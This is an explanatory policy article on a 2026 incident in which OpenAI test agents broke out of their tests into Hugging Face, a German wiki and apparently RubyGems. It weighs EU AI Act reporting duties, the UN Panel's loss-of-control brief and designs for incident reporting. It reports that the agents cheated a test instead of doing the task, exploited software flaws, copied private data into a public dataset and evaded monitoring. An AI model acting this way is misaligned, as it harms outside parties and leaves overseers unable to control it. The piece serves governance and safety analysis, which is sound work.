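Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in probably fell outside the EU's rules. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and its reporting duty applies to models already on the market. The model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Küsters calls this gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

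Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, argues that OpenAI already had a duty to report serious incidents involving the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was on sale in Europe. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the prototype's exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, which strengthens this argument. It is also hard to describe a test of a model that customers can already buy as pre-release research.

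There are also arguments that the Act covers the prototype itself. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases, as Pistillo had argued about internal use in general. The research exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting in the real world once they reached Hugging Face. But the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

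GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is the strongest reason to think the break-in was reportable, but that involvement was partly luck. If OpenAI had tested only the prototype, the damage could have been almost the same, and the duty to report it much less certain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) likewise concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

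### What OpenAI reported and how the AI Office responded

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) noted in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed EU officials about their cases. This does not establish whether OpenAI met a 25 July deadline, though the Commission could not yet fine providers on that date.

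It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and ABC Color based their accounts on a statement by Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the hijacking. Regnier's quoted words don't specify which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the Hugging Face break-in.

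Euractiv also found that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers alleged that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of the allegations. Euractiv inferred that the company might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Act permits a fairly narrow reading, since neither case caused obvious serious harm, but such a reading means the AI Office may not hear about the near misses that come before a disaster.

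The Office's public response was slow at first. At the end of July, Digital SME Alliance told Soares that Europe had responded to the first autonomous intrusion on record with "silence". The Office made its first formal requests on 24 August. In September, Regnier warned companies that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what the companies planned to do. By October, the Commission considered the information volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and was asking both for more, according to Hardwareluxx's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

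The EU's system gave a regulator a reason to ask questions and the power to require answers. It did little for other developers, because companies send their reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, not to one another. Other companies learned about the break-in from Hugging Face's and OpenAI's announcements.

### The UN Panel's brief

No company has to report an incident to the UN, and the UN Panel cannot demand evidence from one. The Panel assessed the break-in in its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Security Council discussed it on 23 September. The Panel relied on the two companies' accounts, METR's investigation and wider research, so it could examine the case only because others had chosen to publish so much.

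The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) lists three conditions for loss of control: an agent has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its environment gives it the opportunity. All three were present in July. The agents pursued a way to cheat the test instead of doing the task they had been given. They could find unknown software flaws and organise hundreds of helpers. Their environment had weak barriers, and its monitoring did not alert the right people until 19 July. The Safety Report had listed very similar conditions in February, when the early signs came from laboratory experiments.

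The Panel does not claim that the break-in was severe. Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI stopped the remaining test runs once it understood what they were doing. The Panel's main conclusion is that this success does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do.

It gives two explanations for what went wrong. The more ordinary one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices while its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they did so. Better barriers would help with the first problem but may not solve the second if agents learn to understand the barriers and plan around them.

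The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. It adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The evidence justifies both statements, since one incident is not enough to estimate a probability. In keeping with its mandate, the Panel makes no recommendations, but it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, as options for governments.

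### Misalignment or negligence?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a company's negligence as a technical puzzle. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of the setup, not a malfunction, because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left some of them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They think that existing corporate liability is reason enough to act, and that the Panel did not need to base its case on contested claims about catastrophe.

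They also criticise the Panel for writing that agents "cheat" or "recognise" a safety conflict. They argue that this wording treats text produced by a model as evidence of a mind and shifts blame from the company to its product.

The Panel answers both points in the brief. It says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". On liability, it describes civil lawsuits as an established way to make those responsible pay, but sees difficulties in establishing who caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and handling losses too large for one company to cover. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel does not keep to its own disclaimer, for instance when it compares agents' reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in people.

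OpenAI's account supports much of their case. The company resumed testing after the outage without understanding what had caused it. It had also given the agents a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A careful developer could have removed those tasks or given agents an acceptable way to give up.

But negligence and misalignment could both have contributed. Agents also left their tests at Anthropic and at a government institute, so one company's carelessness cannot fully explain the behaviour, although a faulty setup contributed at Anthropic too. A court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care would want to know whether training tends to produce this behaviour, because a developer is more clearly at fault for a danger it could have foreseen. The Panel's technical findings would help to answer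 that question. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger argument about emphasis, because a minister who read only about agents' goals might fund alignment research and forget to ask who had approved the test.

### What a common system would need

Countries would first have to agree on what to report. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki probably posed a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but the EU has no clear category for them because they caused no proven serious harm. A common system could also require reports of what the OECD calls a "serious AI hazard", with examples such as an agent that escapes from a test or contacts other agents without permission. Companies would then not have to wait for damage or decide for themselves whether it was serious enough to report. The list would have to be short, since a regulator that received a report on every misbehaving chatbot would miss the important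 cases.

A single channel for reporting incidents would be the next step. For several days in July, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, while OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agents were doing. Hugging Face's announcement was public, so OpenAI could have searched its own records on 16 July. A shared channel could have carried a request to every large developer to do the same that day.

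The channel would need to send short warnings quickly and allow more time for full investigations. A warning should go out within days, with technical details restricted until companies have repaired the flaws, because a full description would also help attackers. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether a particular stage of training caused the behaviour. METR expects this to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

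People who report also need protection. The EU has a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, but a worker in San Francisco may hesitate to rely on an office in Brussels. Companies also have reasons to stay silent, since a frank report can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity. Aviation offers a useful model. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, accident investigators try to prevent the next accident, and a separate process assigns blame. Küsters notes that aviation investigations also cover test flights, while the EU's AI rules have a gap at the testing stage. An AI incident-reporting system built this way could stop prosecutors from using a promptly filed report against the company that filed it, while leaving the company liable for the harm itself. That would preserve most of the incentive that Tucker and colleagues want.

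The hardest requirement is that states share what they learn. The narrow American–Chinese deal on incidents and the pledge made in Paris in November show some willingness to do so, but neither obliges a government to warn the rest of the world. Nuclear safety offers a stronger precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments adopted a treaty that requires states to notify others of accidents whose radiation could cross borders. The Soviet Union had little chance of keeping Chernobyl secret, because instruments in Sweden detected the radiation within two days. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI agents, so unless the victim can trace an attack, other countries depend on the developer or its government to admit what happened.
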